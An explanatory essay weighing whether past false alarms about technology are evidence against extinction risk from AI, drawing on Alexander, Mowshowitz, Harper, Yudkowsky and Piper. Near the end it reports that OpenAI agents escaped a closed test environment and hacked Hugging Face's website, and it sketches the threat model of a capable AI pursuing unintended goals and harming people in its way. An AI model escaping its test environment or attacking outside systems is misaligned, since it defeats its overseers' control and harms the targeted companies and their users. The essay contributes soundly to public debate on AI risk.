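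Warnings about AI usually come with a probability. Mueller finds this suspiciously convenient because, he says, people who give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can claim they were "90 percent right" if humanity survives.

The joke has a serious point, since surviving the decade would tell us very little about whether 10% was the right number. But that is true of every low-probability forecast, including the honest ones. If ten independent dangers each had a 10% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 35% (0.9^10). If humanity survived, someone who had warned of each danger would have raised ten apparent false alarms, yet could have been right about the odds every time.

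In a 2024 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander responded to a much cruder version of the argument. It came from a social media thread, which implied that AI would be fine because people had once worried about coffee and coffee turned out to be fine. Alexander replied that it is just as easy to list dangers that people neglected until they had done great harm, such as tobacco, lead in petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and the tensions in Europe before 1914. To use false alarms as a guide, one would have to show that they are more common than neglected dangers. A few examples can't show this, especially when the person arguing has picked them. Alexander suspects that nobody has shown it and that it may be impossible to show.

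Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, during the decade Harper compares with the present. Public health experts warned within a couple of years that it would poison people, and it did so for decades.

Alexander admits that his own side argues the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. Alexander had found this a useful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible, until he noticed that a single mistaken denial is no stronger evidence than a single mistaken alarm.

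A sceptic could fairly reply to the tobacco example that cigarettes never threatened the whole species. Alexander's list shows that people often underrate serious dangers, but no such list could show that warnings of extinction come true.

Mowshowitz concedes more to the sceptics. In *AI #49*, an early 2024 issue of his newsletter, he says the resemblance between fear of AI and earlier fears that proved false is "a substantial amount" of evidence against the danger, and would be decisive if there were nothing else to go on. But he thinks there is a good deal else, starting with the difference between making a tool and making something smarter than its makers. His approach seems better than Alexander's, because he gives past failures some weight and then considers what is known about AI itself.

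One reader of the newsletter suggested that past predictions failed because nuclear energy, gene editing and aviation never worked as well as people had feared. AI had also disappointed its enthusiasts since the 1950s, so the easiest prediction was that it would fall short again. Harper's examples of AI hype in the 1960s and 1980s fit this explanation. That prediction was reasonable for a long time, but AI has improved so much since early 2024 that it now looks like a poor one.

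### What ten failures are worth

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people have issued ten warnings of human extinction and none has come true. Under a rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance that the eleventh will come true is the number of past warnings that came true plus one, divided by the total number of past warnings plus two. That gives (0+1)/(10+2), or about 8%, which is not a negligible chance of extinction.

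The 8% figure is not a reliable estimate of the danger from AI, because Laplace's rule starts by treating every possible rate of true warnings as equally likely. With no cases, it gives 50%, an absurd starting point for human extinction. After a hundred failed warnings, it gives about 1%. The illustration shows only that a run of failed warnings never brings the odds to zero, and that a short run may leave them uncomfortably high.

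*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the base rate of human extinction (how often it has happened so far) is zero, but calls this "only mild comfort". Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so applying Laplace's rule to years instead of warnings would put the chance of extinction next year at about 1 in 300,000. The estimate is tiny because nearly all of those years passed without any technology that could have killed everyone. The calculation can't settle which past cases resemble AI, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

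A **selection effect**, a distortion in evidence that comes from how it reaches us, also shapes the record of extinction predictions. Nobody can look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so any record people can read will consist entirely of failures, whether the dangers were slight or enormous.

An example from the philosopher John Leslie suggests that our survival can still tell us something about the dangers we have survived, though he used it in a debate about the origin of the universe. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and all of them miss. He should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he wouldn't be there to wonder about it if they had hit him.

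The same reasoning applies to humanity. If each of ten past dangers had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all was about 1 in 1,000, compared with about 90% if each had a 1% chance. Survival therefore favours the view that the dangers were small. Philosophers still dispute how strong this reply is, but it seems to preserve part of the track-record argument. It preserves less of the argument for AI than for nuclear war, because humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for eight decades but has never lived with machines smarter than people.

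### Warnings that come too early

Alexander returned to the subject in a later Astral Codex Ten post, "Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument". He imagines someone taking larger and larger doses of an untested drug. A friend warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, then repeats the warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and each time nothing happens. The person decides the friend is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" isn't a failed prediction when the thing doesn't happen now.

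He was thinking of critics who say AI-risk writers worried about models trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵, and were wrong each time.

The drug example is weak because every drug is poisonous at some dose, whereas people disagree about whether AI has a fatal dose at all. Readers raised this objection in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, and one of them gave a numerical example. Someone who is 99% sure that something will happen within 1,000 days, with each day equally likely, should hardly change their mind after one quiet day. After 990 quiet days, they should think it about as likely as not that the thing will never happen. Failed early warnings are therefore evidence against a danger, but how strong that evidence is depends on when the danger was supposed to arrive.

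Another reader asked how anyone could apply this to AI, where there is no obvious point by which we should already be dead. Someone replied that people could spread their expectations over time or computing power, though it isn't clear which to choose. AI-risk writers who name neither a date nor a level of capability are open to a version of Mueller's complaint, since nothing that happens could count against them.

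Harper uses history better than the coffee thread does, because he concedes that some past dangers were real and tries to explain why alarm comes in waves. If he is right that rapid change frightens people, many people would be afraid in the 2020s whether or not AI was dangerous, so the amount of fear is poor evidence of danger. Alexander's posts don't refute this point, but it gives no reason to dismiss arguments about how AI systems work, which Mowshowitz thinks are better evidence.

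### Do the worried think the end is certain?

The fatalism about AI that Harper objects to is the belief that people are "too greedy to develop A.I. slowly and safely". Anyone who believed that would have little reason to issue the best-known public warnings. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Two months later hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Harper asks governments for much the same thing.

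Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI-risk writers, is a harder case. In 2023 he wrote in Time magazine that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He was arguing for a worldwide halt to large training runs, so the qualifier about present conditions matters as much as "without a great effort on our part" did in Wells's forecast.

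Yudkowsky had come closer to fatalism a year earlier, in a post on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was not going to survive and should aim to die with dignity, but he measured dignity by how much people improved the odds of survival. Harper could reasonably call this mood a panic, but it did not lead Yudkowsky to give up, which is the consequence Harper fears.

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the online panic of September 2026, did not behave like a fatalist either. According to Fortune (2026), he began a media tour on the day he posted his warning that AI could end humanity, which he would have had little reason to do if he believed that nothing could be done.

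The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, while an article in Fortune was more critical. Mueller's essay, which appeared eight days after the Fortune article, doesn't mention Coxon but treats talk of a 10% chance of extinction as the latest in a long line of extravagant fears.

Fortune suggests several reasons why this warning spread further than earlier ones. One was Coxon's "authoritative confidence" that the threat was real. The public was also uneasy about jobs and the energy that data centres use, which is the sort of background anxiety Harper would expect in a time of rapid change. But people had also just learned that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This evidence of how AI systems behave would have been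 a reason for concern in a calmer decade too.

Harper's charge may still fit some readers of Coxon's post, since a post can leave readers with a feeling of doom that its writer did not intend. It also fits some of the people who build AI. Developers often argue that if they don't build a dangerous system, a less careful rival will. This argument treats the outcome as settled and excuses them from stopping, which are the two features of fatalism that Harper dislikes. He made a related point in The Atlantic in June 2025, when he attacked the way technology companies were selling AI as a substitute for human relationships. The good news, he wrote, was that "nothing about this is inevitable" (quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'*).

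### Čapek's robots and today's AI

Harper says that many of AI engineers' fears, including the fear of a robot takeover, first appeared in the early 20th century. But the robots in *R.U.R.* hate people, while AI-risk writers mostly fear a very capable system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend and harms people because they are in the way, which it could do without feeling anything.

Mowshowitz defended this view in *AI #49* against the journalist Timothy Lee, who had warned that thinking of AI as a kind of person leads to mistakes, including the fear of extinction. Mowshowitz replied that one can reach the same fear without the comparison. He argued that people will want AI agents because agents are useful, and that few existed at the time only because nobody could get them to work. He warned readers to "watch out" the moment agents "even sort of work."

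About two and a half years later, agents worked well enough to break into Hugging Face. Anyone who counts the failed warnings about technology should also count this successful one, although one success is a short track record and "watch out" is not a very precise forecast.

Harper's 2025 article in The Atlantic was mainly about what AI is. He wrote that large language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", and that they produce text by statistically guessing the next word. If he is right, they are much less like Čapek's robots than readers of the Times essay might suppose, because the robots understood their situation well.

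The journalist Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument in 2026 that this describes only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text from the internet. Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an old model that had been through no other stage. Instead of answering, it continued the sentence with invented details about a president who resigned. Developers of modern chatbots add further stages, in which the model learns to follow instructions and to give answers that its makers and users approve of. A chatbot can even produce the least likely next word on request, which would be odd if it could only guess the most likely one.

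As Piper admits, GPT-2 is a weak model as well as an untrained assistant, so the comparison exaggerates how much the later stages of training contribute. A reader objected that a modern chatbot is still a next-word predictor, since the later training only changes which words it predicts, and that most of its information comes from the first stage. The objection is correct as far as it goes, but producing text one piece at a time doesn't show how capable a chatbot is, just as producing one move at a time doesn't show how well a chess program plays.

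Piper's better evidence is what the systems do. She asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to find and install GPT-2 on her computer, and GPT-2 was running within five minutes. Meanwhile, another copy of Claude was rewriting parts of a video game for her. When the game crashed, that copy found her screenshot of the error message, worked out the cause and fixed it. Whether this counts as understanding makes little difference to the danger, because an agent that can break into a company's website is a threat to the company either way.

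Piper does not claim any of this proves AI will turn against people. She thinks there are reasons to believe AI will never develop a will that could put it at odds with humanity, and also reasons to contact Congress.
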